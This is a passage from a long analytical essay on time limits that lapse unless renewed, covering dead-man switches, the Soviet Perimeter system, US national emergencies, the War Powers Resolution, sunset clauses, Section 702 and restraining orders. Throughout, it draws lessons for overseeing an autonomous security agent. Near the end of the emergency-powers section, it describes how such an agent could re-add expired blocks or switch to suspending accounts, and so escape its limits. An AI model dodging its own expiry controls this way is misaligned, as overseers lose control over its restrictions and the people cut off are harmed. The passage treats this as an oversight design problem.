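The heartbeats in this design come from software, so they don't even prove that a person is present. An agent that has started to write insecure code keeps signing heartbeats, and the switch does nothing until somebody notices and shuts the agent down. Deochake says explicitly that detection has to come from elsewhere. A company could make the heartbeats depend on a person, for instance by having the directing agent stop signing unless an operator confirms it at the start of each shift. But the company would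 then have to deal with the habits that Fruhstorfer and colleagues saw in train drivers.

A heartbeat can report a machine's condition as well as show that it is still running. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC Systems* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers in which each machine's heartbeat includes a signed device status. If the status is clean, the machine gets a new lease. If it is dirty, the system starts removing the machine. This catches some problems in machines that are still sending heartbeats, if the status check can detect them.

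Neither kind of heartbeat affects work that no longer needs the credential, such as the queued jobs that Zhu and Wang describe or the 2 a.m. block on the supplier.

### Silence that starts something

The switches described so far mostly withdraw something, such as power, orders or access. Other switches start an action when contact ends. For example, a DDoS victim can arrange in advance for a filter to start if it loses contact with its provider. A cut cable can trigger the filter just as an attack would.

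The most extreme case is Perimeter, a 1980s Soviet system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Most public information about it comes from later interviews with people who worked on it, including Valery Yarynich, a former officer, and their accounts differ on some points. In the usual version, silence was only one of several conditions for a launch. Officials first had to activate the system during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and other sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checked whether it could still reach the military command. Authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker only if the system detected explosions and could not reach the command. The crew would then make the final decision. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

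The table compares what each switch does with silence and what happens if the silence was innocent.

| Switch | Silence before it acts | Action | Cost of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train, lone driver | 60 seconds | Emergency brake | A delay, and possibly a blocked line |
| Kraken's countdown | 60 seconds, if the trader follows the advice | Cancels all orders | Missed trades or a lost stop-loss |
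| Drone | Usually seconds | Returns, lands or continues | An abandoned flight, or a collision if the plan is bad |
| Deochake's credentials | Up to 40 seconds | Workers lose access | Work stops halfway |
| DDoS signaling | 7.5 minutes | Starts filtering | Some visitors can't connect |
| Perimeter | Not publicly known | Passes launch authority to a crew | Possibly nuclear war |

A railway can accept an occasional false stop, so its switch stops the train on silence alone. When a false trigger would be more harmful, designers make the switch wait longer or require a second sign that something is wrong. Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, reportedly required several signs and still left the final launch decision to people.

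A dead-man switch that starts an action when nobody responds can also be triggered by anyone who can block the response. Suppose a manufacturer tells its security agent to disconnect the whole factory if no analyst answers within ten minutes. An attacker who can't get into the factory's machines could then stop production by flooding the analysts' phones with calls. If the agent instead lifted its blocks when nobody answered, the same calls would let the attacker in.

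Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a human mistake less likely. Leaders who receive a warning of incoming missiles have only minutes to decide whether to launch their own before losing them. If they know that retaliation will follow even if they die, they can wait to find out whether the warning is false. But Perimeter also added a machine whose own mistakes could have contributed to a war.

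## Do time limits on emergency powers end the emergencies?

Long before designers of autonomous systems did, governments had to decide whether an action should stand if nobody confirms or cancels it. After an attack or an earthquake, a president can give orders within minutes, while a parliament may need days to meet and debate. Many legal systems therefore let the executive act first and alone, but end the power after a set time unless another body confirms it. The president is like the security agent in the 2 a.m. block, and the parliament is like the analyst.

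An expiry default is harder to maintain for emergency powers than for file server leases because a government, unlike a workstation, often wants to keep its powers and has lawyers who can look for ways to do so.

### Six months in Rome

In a crisis, the Roman Senate could ask a consul, one of the Republic's two elected leaders, to name a dictator. The dictator commanded alone for at most six months, and custom required him to resign sooner if he finished the task. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus gave up the office after 16 days.

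Rome appointed dictators dozens of times over about three centuries, and they seem to have obeyed the time limit. But Rome had no separate force that could remove a dictator who stayed past it. Sulla, who had captured the city with his own army, became dictator in 82 BC without a time limit and later resigned by choice. Caesar, who also had an army, became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC.

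### Renewals that get harder

Some modern constitutions make later renewals harder to get than the first. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the members, and every later one needs 60 percent.

Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a steeper scale for the United States in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president would act alone for a week or two, until Congress could vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60 percent, the two after that 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent. A government that needs the opposition's votes has to show the opposition what it is doing. If a threat lasts for years, the legislature has time to address it through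 ordinary laws.

Spain's experience in 2020 suggests what such a scale would do. The Spanish government can declare a "state of alarm" for 15 days, after which the lower house has to approve any extension. In March, 321 of the 350 members voted to extend the pandemic emergency. In June, 177 voted for the sixth extension. Ackerman's scale would have required 210 votes by then, so the emergency would have ended about two weeks earlier.

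In the autumn, the Spanish government asked for a single six-month extension and got it. The Constitutional Court ruled the extension unconstitutional because it left the house without regular control over the emergency, but the ruling came in October 2021, more than five months after the emergency had ended.

A strict limit can also lead a government to use a different power. South Africa responded to the pandemic under a disaster law instead of declaring a state of emergency. The law let a minister extend the measures one month at a time without a vote, and the minister did so until April 2022. Courts could still review the measures, but the 60 percent rule did not apply. In France, the cabinet can declare a state of emergency for 12 days, and parliament has to approve anything longer. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times. The emergency ended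 two years after the attacks, once a new law had made several of the emergency powers part of ordinary policing.

Requiring another body to renew emergency powers does little to limit them if the executive controls that body. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire in 1937. By then the parliament contained only Nazis and their invited guests, and it extended the act twice.

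### A president who renews his own emergencies

In the United States, declaring a national emergency gives the president access to special powers in many laws. Until the 1970s, a declaration stayed in force unless someone ended it, and in 1973 a Senate committee found that one from 1933 was still in effect. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency now ends on the anniversary of its declaration unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

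The person who renews the emergency is therefore the one who declared it, or a successor in the same office. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list current to June 2026, shows how this has worked. Its first 65 entries run from November 1979 to May 2020, so each of these emergencies has had at least six anniversaries on which it could have expired. Counting them by their status gives this result:

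| Status in June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| Still in force through annual notices | 30 |
| Ended by a president's order | 30 |
| Ended by a resolution of Congress | 1 |
| Expired under the Act | 1 |
| No continuation or termination on record | 3 |

Nearly half of the emergencies in the table are still in force. When presidents wanted to end one, they almost always issued an order rather than letting it expire. So although the law makes emergencies expire by default, in practice they usually continue until a president ends them.

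The oldest emergency still in effect dates from November 14, 1979, when President Carter declared it during the hostage crisis in Iran. Presidents have continued it 46 times, most recently in November 2025. Many notices come in batches. On October 16, 2025, President Trump continued three emergencies, concerning drug traffickers (1995), Sudan (1997) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (2006). Officials may have examined each one first, but the Act doesn't require any evidence of that.

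In 2014 President Obama ended the substantive provisions of the 2003 order protecting Iraq's development fund, but he left in place the emergency it had declared. Presidents have continued that emergency ever since, most recently in May 2026, probably because later orders expanded the same declaration. Once other measures depend on an emergency, letting it expire becomes harder, whatever has happened to the original problem.

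### The few that were not renewed

A second Iran emergency, from 1995, may have lapsed by accident. President Obama continued it on January 13, 2017, a week before leaving office, and President Trump next continued it on March 12, 2018. The Brennan Center counts a year from the date of Obama's notice, and so considers the emergency to have "technically lapsed" for the two months before Trump's. But the Act counts from the emergency's anniversary, March 15, and both notices fell within the 90 days before it, so a lawyer could argue that there was no gap. The sanctions continued either way, because an expiry has little practical effect if nobody notices it or acts on it.

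President Carter declared a third Iran emergency in April 1980. He revoked its prohibitions in January 1981, when the hostages came home, but left the emergency in effect. No president seems to have continued or terminated it since, so under the Act it should have ended that April. The records of the 2009 swine flu emergency and the 2020 power grid emergency also lack a notice of continuation or termination. In these three cases, the expiry default probably removed declarations that presidents no longer needed. But it left no public record that the emergencies were over, so anyone checking has to infer that from the absence of a continuation notice.

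The only emergency that the Brennan Center marks as expired concerned Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. President Clinton declared it in 2000. In June 2012, President Obama declared a new emergency that kept the restriction on the same property in place after the old one expired. He ended the new emergency in 2015.

Export controls have a similar history. Presidents declared emergencies to keep them in place in 1983, 1984, 1990, twice in 1994, and in 2001, generally because Congress had not renewed the law behind them before it expired. The 2001 emergency is still in force.

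### Who has to win the vote

Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end the emergency at the Mexican border. President Trump vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued until President Biden ended it in 2021. Trump declared it again in 2025. Congress has ended only one emergency on the list, the pandemic emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed that resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

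The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 during the dispute over the border, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. Congress would have to vote again each year to continue it. If Congress let an emergency lapse, the same president could not declare another over the same circumstances. A president would then need a majority in both chambers to keep an emergency going, whereas today the support of one-third of either chamber is enough.

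A Senate committee approved the bill in 2019, and members of Congress have reintroduced it since, but it has not replaced the annual notice. In February 2026, President Trump used a notice to continue an emergency declared in 1996 over ships near Cuba.

The bill would also affect fewer emergencies than it seems to. The 2019 version kept the old procedure for emergencies that rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main law behind economic sanctions, unless the president also used other emergency powers. The Brennan Center marks 28 of the 30 older emergencies still in force as involving IEEPA, so as many as 28 could stay on the president's annual renewal.

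The reasons for that exception make up much of the case against a short limit. If Congress missed a deadline because of an unrelated budget dispute, a freeze on a bank account would lapse. The owner could move the money abroad that afternoon, and a vote the next morning would not bring it back. Foreign governments under sanctions might also wait for the next deadline before making concessions.

Thirty emergencies would require thirty votes a year in each chamber, not counting any declared since May 2020. Leaders would probably combine them into one bill, so members would approve the emergencies over Sudan, Somalia and cyberattacks together. Congress also might be unable to meet in the first month after a severe attack, although a law could delay the start of the 30-day limit until Congress can meet.

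Another objection is that the first vote comes when legislators are least likely to refuse, in the first weeks after an attack. Three days after September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible, with only one vote against it across both chambers. The authorization had no end date, and presidents relied on it for more than two decades. An early vote can therefore make a president's temporary power permanent, unless Congress's approval also expires. Ackerman's rising majorities address this by making later votes, when people know more, the hardest to win.

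Annual renewal by Congress may well be too blunt for sanctions. The case for the bill is stronger for emergencies that give the president power over people or money at home, because Congress can usually pass an ordinary law within weeks if the need is real.

### The 60-day clock in the Iran war

Unlike the National Emergencies Act, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives the decision on renewal to Congress. Anderson (2026) explains its two main provisions in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*. A president has to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president has to stop using those forces within 60 days of the report's arrival or due date, whichever is earlier, unless Congress authorizes the action. The president can extend this by up to 30 days, but only by certifying that the forces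 need the time to withdraw safely.

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. The table shows two day counts, the first following from the Trump administration's argument and the second calculated as if the clock had never stopped.

| Date | Event | Administration's count | Continuous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Trump reports to Congress | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| April 7 | Ceasefire | Day 36, clock ends | Day 36 |
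| May 1 | First deadline | No clock running | Day 60 |
| July 7 | US strikes resume | New report due by July 9 | Day 127 |
| September 7 | Second deadline | Day 60 | Day 189 |
| September 15 | House votes to end the war | Day 68 | Day 197 |

On May 1, the day of the first deadline, President Trump wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated." If that was true, the deadline had nothing left to end. In the same letter, he described the threat from Iran as still significant.

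Earlier presidents of both parties had used versions of this argument. President Biden, for example, treated several rounds of strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as separate actions, each with its own 60 days. Anderson points out that those presidents had mostly applied it to operations they could plausibly describe as independent. In the Gulf, US forces had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 they disabled and boarded an Iranian-flagged ship. The law also covers situations where fighting is imminent, so a pause in the shooting does not by itself stop the 60-day clock. Presidents who wanted to treat operations as separate had publicly filed new reports, but the administration filed none publicly on the blockade or the boarding.

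In June, Trump signed a memorandum with Iran that was supposed to extend the ceasefire indefinitely. The US resumed strikes on July 7 after Iran attacked commercial ships. Trump notified Congress in a letter dated July 10, and the administration regarded the notice as opening a new 60-day window, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026).

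Critics objected that there had been only one war. Justin Amash, a former Republican congressman, wrote, "You don't get to pause it and then pretend it's a different war." Wilkins (2026) quotes his post in *‘Not How It Works’*, an article on an antiwar site. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the clock had never reset because the hostilities had never durably ended. The text of the law supports the critics, since it makes no provision for restarting the clock. If any ceasefire of a few weeks could restart it, a president could fight indefinitely in 60-day periods.

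The second clock, counted from the day the new report was due, ran out on September 7, but the war continued. On September 15 the House voted 220 to 204 to end it, its third such vote since June, but none of the resolutions had reached the president's desk, according to ABC7 Chicago's *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026). Later that month the Senate rejected a resolution to limit the president's war powers in Iran, although one more Republican supported it than before, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). By then the deadline had passed under either way of counting.

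### Why silence did not end the war

The War Powers Resolution sets a deadline that is supposed to end an unauthorized war without any action by Congress. But the president, who commands the forces, also interprets the deadline. When the president decides that it does not apply, members of Congress who disagree have to pass a binding resolution and then win a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

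They came closest in June, when both chambers passed a resolution calling on Trump to end the war. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic and probably not binding, because it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. The 1973 law let such resolutions end a military action, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in another case that Congress can't bind the executive without sending its decision to the president. The day after the June vote, the Senate rejected a version that would have been binding, when two Republicans changed sides, arguing that the president needed room to negotiate.

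Courts have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether the president had broken the law. One obstacle is standing, the rule that a person who sues must have personally suffered a concrete injury. An individual member of Congress usually can't sue over a vote that Congress as a whole was denied. Anderson thinks service members sent into the conflict would have a better chance. Many judges have also declined to step in unless Congress as an institution has clearly opposed the president. The June resolution might have helped show such opposition, but the next day's vote would have weakened the argument.

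Anderson sees some value in the limit. Presidents have adjusted the pace and scope of operations so they could claim to comply, and the Trump administration took care to describe a naval operation in May as temporary and separate from the war. It is hard to know how much difference this made. The ceasefire came more than three weeks before the first deadline, and its timing alone doesn't show that the deadline contributed to it.

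Money may be a more effective limit, because a president depends more on Congress the longer a war lasts. A president can also dispute whether hostilities have ended much more easily than whether the money has run out. The Congressional Budget Office put the war's cost at more than $38 billion by August 1, with another $2 billion to $3 billion each month. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time.

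### Tariffs for 150 days

A time limit on tariffs worked better in the same year, at least in a narrow sense. In 2025 President Trump declared the US trade deficit a national emergency and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on almost every country. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump then turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for 150 days, and imposed 10 percent worldwide. Wiseman (2026) explains in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that only Congress could extend them, and that it was unlikely to do so with elections due in November and voters unhappy about prices.

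The tariffs were due to end at 12:01 a.m. on July 24. The day before, the administration announced new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on 60 trading partners, which together supply 99 percent of US imports. The new tariffs were to take effect just as the old ones expired (Wiseman and Anderson, 2026, *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*). They rest on Section 301 of the same law, which covers unfair trade practices. The administration's stated reason was that the countries had not properly banned imports made with forced labor. Representative Richard Neal, a senior Democrat, called that justification "too convenient to be taken seriously."

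For most importers, then, the end of the temporary tariffs brought little relief. But while Section 122 had let the president act immediately and against every country, Section 301 required the administration to investigate, make findings about each country and publish a proposal. In the month after the proposal, some countries tightened their rules and qualified for a lower rate. India's rate fell from 12.5 to 10 percent. The limit did not end the tariffs, but it moved them to a power that requires more procedure. That may be the most a short time limit can achieve when the executive has other powers to use.

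Section 301 tariffs also have a time limit. They end after four years unless a representative of the industry that benefits asks in writing for them to continue. One request is enough, and the people who can make it have the most to lose if the tariffs end.

Time limits are also easier to enforce on tariffs than on wars, because an importer charged under an expired power can document a financial injury and sue. After the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, the government had to send refunds, and monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March 2026. Few of the people affected by an unauthorized war can bring a claim that a court will hear.

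### Designing a limit that holds

These cases differ in who can renew the power, whether its time limit can restart, whether another power can replace it, and who can enforce its expiry.

| Power | Who renews | Can the clock restart? | Substitute | Who enforces the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergency | The president | Yes, by a new declaration | Another emergency | Courts, but renewal makes this rarely necessary |
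| US military action | Congress | Disputed | Older war authorizations | So far, nobody |
| Section 122 tariffs | Congress | The law does not say | Section 301 | Courts, when importers sue |
| South African emergency | National Assembly, by rising majorities | Possibly, by a new declaration | The disaster law | Courts |

A company that lets its security agent's blocks expire faces the same four choices. If the agent can renew its own blocks, an expiry date may limit them as little as it has limited the 1979 Iran emergency. Having an analyst decide on renewals solves this only if the agent can't bypass the analyst.

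An agent doesn't need bad intentions to do so. Suppose a block expires after 24 hours, the supplier's server resumes its backup job, and a minute later the agent detects the same traffic and adds a new block. The agent treats this as a new incident, but if the cycle repeats for a month, the supplier's connection is down the whole time except for thirty one-minute breaks. Or the agent might suspend the supplier's account when the block expires, much as the administration replaced one tariff with another.

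A limit on each rule does not cover either case, so the company should also limit the total time the agent can restrict any one supplier, by whatever means. For example, it could allow 24 hours in any seven days and require a person's approval for more. The firewall and the account system would have to enforce the total, because an agent that keeps its own count could decide, as Trump did in May, that the clock has stopped. If a real intruder outlasts the 24 hours, the agent cannot automatically block them for the next six days, so it is essential that somebody reads the first alert.

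## Do sunset clauses make legislatures review their laws?

Legislatures put end dates on ordinary laws as well as on emergency powers. Suppose a US law lets the police read old emails without a warrant. If the law is permanent, repealing it takes a majority in each chamber of Congress and the president's signature, unless Congress can override a veto. Its supporters can therefore keep it by holding the House, the Senate or the presidency. A sunset clause gives that advantage to the law's opponents, because the law ends unless Congress renews it through the same process.

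American legislators understood from the start that an end date shifts voting power. In a debate on import duties in the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an end date the president or a single chamber could block a repeal, and James Madison's proposal for an end date won. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) traces the idea through two centuries of American law. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding because it would also oblige legislators to debate the army and vote on it in public at least once every two years. But a sunset clause requires only a vote to keep a law, and legislators can vote without studying the law first.

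### The theory of temporary laws

Gersen's main argument is that legislators know more about a law after three years than on the day they pass it. By then, the fear that follows an attack or a disaster has usually faded too. A temporary law lets legislators act at once and postpone the long-term commitment. This helps most when the first decision is likely to be wrong. If that decision was right, the second vote takes up time and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

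A temporary law is also easier to pass, because opponents can settle for an end date. If the law ends in its third year, they have little reason to fight for repeal in the second. But supporters have to assemble a majority again to renew it. Gersen finds no general answer to whether temporary or permanent laws take more work overall. Another drawback is that a bill too weak to pass as a permanent law may pass as a temporary one and then stay in force through renewals.

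The third part of the theory is repeated bargaining. A lobbyist who misleads legislators about a temporary law has to face them again when the law comes up for renewal. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors fund a young company in stages and can stop if its results disappoint.

Interest groups should also pay less for a law that ends. If a tax break is worth $v$ a year to an industry, and the industry values next year's money at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, a permanent break is worth $v/(1-\delta)$. A break that lasts $k$ years, with no prospect of renewal, is worth

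$$v\,\frac{1-\delta^{k}}{1-\delta}$$

With an annual discount factor of $\delta = 0.95$, a three-year break is worth 14 percent of a permanent one, and a ten-year break is worth 40 percent. However, an industry that expects renewals will pay for the break in installments.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that members of Congress like temporary provisions because the constant threat of expiry lets them extract more from interest groups, which have to come back each time to protect what they have. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions were due to expire. A congressional list from 2010 had 251, of which 69 were to expire that year.

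Budget rules encouraged the increase. If a tax break costs $1 billion a year, a permanent version costs $10 billion over a ten-year budget period, while a two-year version costs only $2 billion. Congress can renew the two-year version four times, for the same total of $10 billion. Viswanathan (2007) argues that Congress uses sunset clauses to disguise lasting tax laws as temporary ones.

Gersen and Kysar disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gersen favors temporary laws mainly for new and uncertain risks, and Kysar's presumption against them is weaker for emergencies and experiments. They disagree about whether legislators use the information they have when deciding whether to renew a law. Gersen's examples support both views. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but it let a tax exclusion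 for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992. It rewrote much of the Superfund law on toxic waste when renewing it in 1986, while for some other programs it changed only the expiration date.

Expiring laws also take up legislators' time. Gersen cites research finding that they significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 percent of congressional committee chairs in 1992.

### Britain's annual list

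From the 19th century, the British Parliament renewed temporary laws with very little work by regularly passing Expiring Laws Continuance Acts. Each Act listed laws that would otherwise end and extended them all, usually for a year.

Some laws stayed on the list for decades. The Ballot Act of 1872, which introduced the secret ballot, was due to expire in 1880. Parliament kept renewing it until 1918 and then made it permanent. In 1919 Parliament extended wartime powers over foreigners for one year, then renewed them annually until the Immigration Act of 1971 replaced them.

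Members could propose striking a law from the list, and some used the chance to debate it. But a law was removed only if someone objected and won the vote. The expiry was mostly a formality, as with the US president's annual emergency notices.

### Texas pays for the review

The Texas Sunset Act of 1977 gives most state agencies a date, usually 12 years away, on which they cease to exist unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public, with its own director and staff, reviews these agencies before the legislature decides.

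The agency first writes an evaluation of itself. The commission's staff then interview the agency's managers, the businesses it regulates, interest groups and members of the public, and publish a report with recommendations. The commission holds a public hearing and decides at a second meeting which recommendations to adopt. If the commission wants to keep the agency, it has to supply a draft bill, which the legislature can amend or reject. If the legislature does not renew the agency, the agency has a year to wind down its work.

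By 2023 this process had abolished 95 agencies, 42 of them outright and 53 with some of their functions moved elsewhere. The commission reviews about 20 to 30 agencies for each two-year session. If it averaged 25 per session from 1979 to 2023, it did about 575 reviews, and roughly one in six led to abolition and one in 14 to outright abolition. The most common result is that an agency continues with changes. These figures don't measure whether the abolitions were wise.

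A thorough review doesn't guarantee a decision. In 2009 the legislature went home without renewing several agencies, including the transportation department, and the governor had to call a special session. In 2017 the head of the state senate held up the renewal of the medical board and other agencies to force a special session on unrelated bills, including one on transgender people's use of bathrooms. The legislature then renewed the agencies, but the bathroom bill failed. An approaching expiry gives bargaining power to anyone who can block the renewal, whatever they think of what is being renewed.

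### Why other states gave up

Colorado, Florida and Alabama passed the first broad sunset laws in 1976, and eventually 36 states had one. By 1992 only 22 still used them.

The burden of the reviews was a large part of the reason. Agencies had to prepare for them and committees had to conduct them, but legislators saw few benefits. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, concluded that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. But Lyons and Freeman, whom Gersen also cites, found that Tennessee's legislators reviewed agencies more under the state's sunset law.

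The workload depends heavily on the length of the term. The Texas law originally covered 177 agencies, which on a 12-year cycle means about 30 reviews per two-year session. Alabama reviews its agencies every four years, and on that schedule Texas would need almost 90 per session. A state that chose a short term to be strict, but hired nobody to do the reviews, was unlikely to get them done well.

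A sunset review may be useful to legislators even if it abolishes nothing. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that gives the legislature influence over agencies that would otherwise answer mainly to the governor. That influence is a different benefit from removing laws that no longer work.

### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. The table shows what happened to them and to a related power from 2004.

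| Year | What Congress did | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Made 14 provisions permanent, extended two to 2009 | Companies ordered to hand over records could consult a lawyer and challenge the order |
| 2010 | Extended the remaining powers by a year | Nothing |
| 2011 | Extended them by three months, then by four years | Nothing |
| 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then extended them to 2019 | The government's bulk collection of phone records ended |
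| 2019 | Extended them by three months in a spending bill | Nothing |
| 2020 | Failed to agree on a renewal | The powers expired |

Congress renewed the same surveillance program in 2011 but not in 2015. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using one of the provisions to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, which many members of Congress had not known when they last voted. The expiry date gave opponents a chance to block the law. In theory, legislators gather such information before renewal, but here it came from a leak.

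The powers that expired in 2020 covered orders for business records, wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another, and surveillance of foreign suspects with no known link to a foreign group. The House and the Senate passed different versions of a renewal. President Trump then threatened a veto, and the House called off its final vote. After the powers expired, the law on business records reverted to its narrower version from before 2001. Investigators could still use the expired powers in cases that had begun before the expiry.

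### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require US companies to hand over the calls and emails of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, and the agencies don't need a separate order for each target. They had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. Some targets write to Americans, so the agencies collect some Americans' messages too. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for those messages.

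Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for five years in 2012 without changes. In 2018 it renewed the law for six more years and required a court order for a narrow class of FBI searches in criminal cases. At the end of 2023 it extended the law by four months through the annual defense bill, and in April 2024 it renewed it for two years. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes in that renewal. A general warrant requirement failed in the House on a tied vote.

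The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to 57,000 in 2023 and 5,500 in 2024. An analysis on Lawfare attributes the drop to both the 2024 renewal law and the FBI's own reforms. More than half of the drop came before the renewal, so the law can't explain all of it. An agency whose powers are about to expire has good reason to fix its practices before the vote, and the figures fit that explanation, although the FBI was also under pressure from the court. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the number rose to 7,413 in 2025, after the renewal.

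The next renewal failed. In April 2026 Congress extended the law by ten days and then by about six weeks. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed. On June 5 seven Republicans joined Democrats to defeat an extension in a procedural vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House then failed to pass a short extension before its recess (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)), and the law expired on June 12.

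Opponents had wanted a warrant requirement for years, but Democratic support for the law collapsed because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Legislators were judging who would use the power as well as how well it had worked. Who would use it is arguably a proper consideration for a renewal, since under a permanent law the power would have passed to Pulte without a vote.

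### Surveillance after the expiry

The surveillance continued after Congress ended the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that any order issued under the law stays in effect until the order itself expires. In March 2026, shortly before the original deadline, the court had approved a new set of procedures for one year. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can go on until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law ended.

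Companies have little power to refuse. Yahoo tried in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law expired, but the court ordered it to comply. The government has also renewed its orders early before past deadlines, according to Mondaq's *Congress again approaches deadline for extending FISA 702 authorities*. Renewing early can give an agency up to a year beyond the date Congress chose.

A delay like this gives legislators time to negotiate without an immediate loss of intelligence, but it also makes the deadline easier to miss. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could have avoided.

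In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes how some members hoped to put it into the annual defense bill before the new Congress took office. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. By November 18 negotiators had not settled the question. If the law goes into the bill, members who oppose it will have to vote against the whole defense program to vote against the law.

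### When renewal included a review

Renewal led to real changes when opponents had both new facts and enough votes to let the law expire, as they did in 2015. They had neither in 2011. When there were no new facts, Congress mostly just set a later expiration date, particularly when it put the extension into a larger bill that it had to pass anyway.

Texas paid people to find the facts, so its reviews did not have to wait for a leak. Its 12-year term also kept the number of reviews low enough for a small staff. Twelve years is a long time to keep a bad agency, but a four-year term with no staff would probably have kept it longer.

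A company with a security agent can copy either system. If 200 blocks expire on Monday morning and the analyst can renew them all with one button, the analyst is like a British member of Parliament with the annual list. Under the Texas method, the company would let most blocks expire without discussion. For each of the few it may want to keep, someone would prepare a short file with the evidence for the block, the supplier's account and a recommendation. This takes more work per block, so it works only if the agent doesn't create more candidates for long-term blocks than the staff can investigate.

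## Which restrictions on people already lapse unless someone confirms them?

Judges, police officers, banks and doctors sometimes restrict people on partial information, and many of these restrictions end unless somebody confirms them. A judge may have to restrict someone on the same afternoon as the request, after hearing only from that person's opponent. A legislature that renews a law, by contrast, has usually had years to see how it works.

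### A judge who has heard one side

Suppose a company discovers that an engineer who has just resigned is about to give its design files to a competitor. If the company's lawyers warn the engineer that they are going to court, the engineer can send the files that evening. A US federal judge can therefore forbid the transfer with a temporary restraining order, without telling the engineer first.

Rule 65(b) of the federal rules for civil cases, in University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, sets the conditions. The company must present sworn facts that clearly show it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the court could hear the engineer. Its lawyer must explain in writing why the court should not require notice. The order ends at a time the judge chooses, at most 14 days later. The judge can extend it for an equal period for a good reason,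 and the engineer can agree to a longer extension.

Meanwhile, the court has to schedule a hearing on whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, as published by Counsel Stack, this hearing takes precedence over almost everything else on the judge's calendar. If the company does not pursue its request at the hearing, the judge must dissolve the temporary order. The engineer can also ask the judge to lift the order sooner, normally on two days' notice.

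The first order is relatively easy to get but short. To get the longer one, the company has to persuade the judge again, with the engineer's lawyer present, that it will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided. The engineer does not have to prove anything for the restriction to end.

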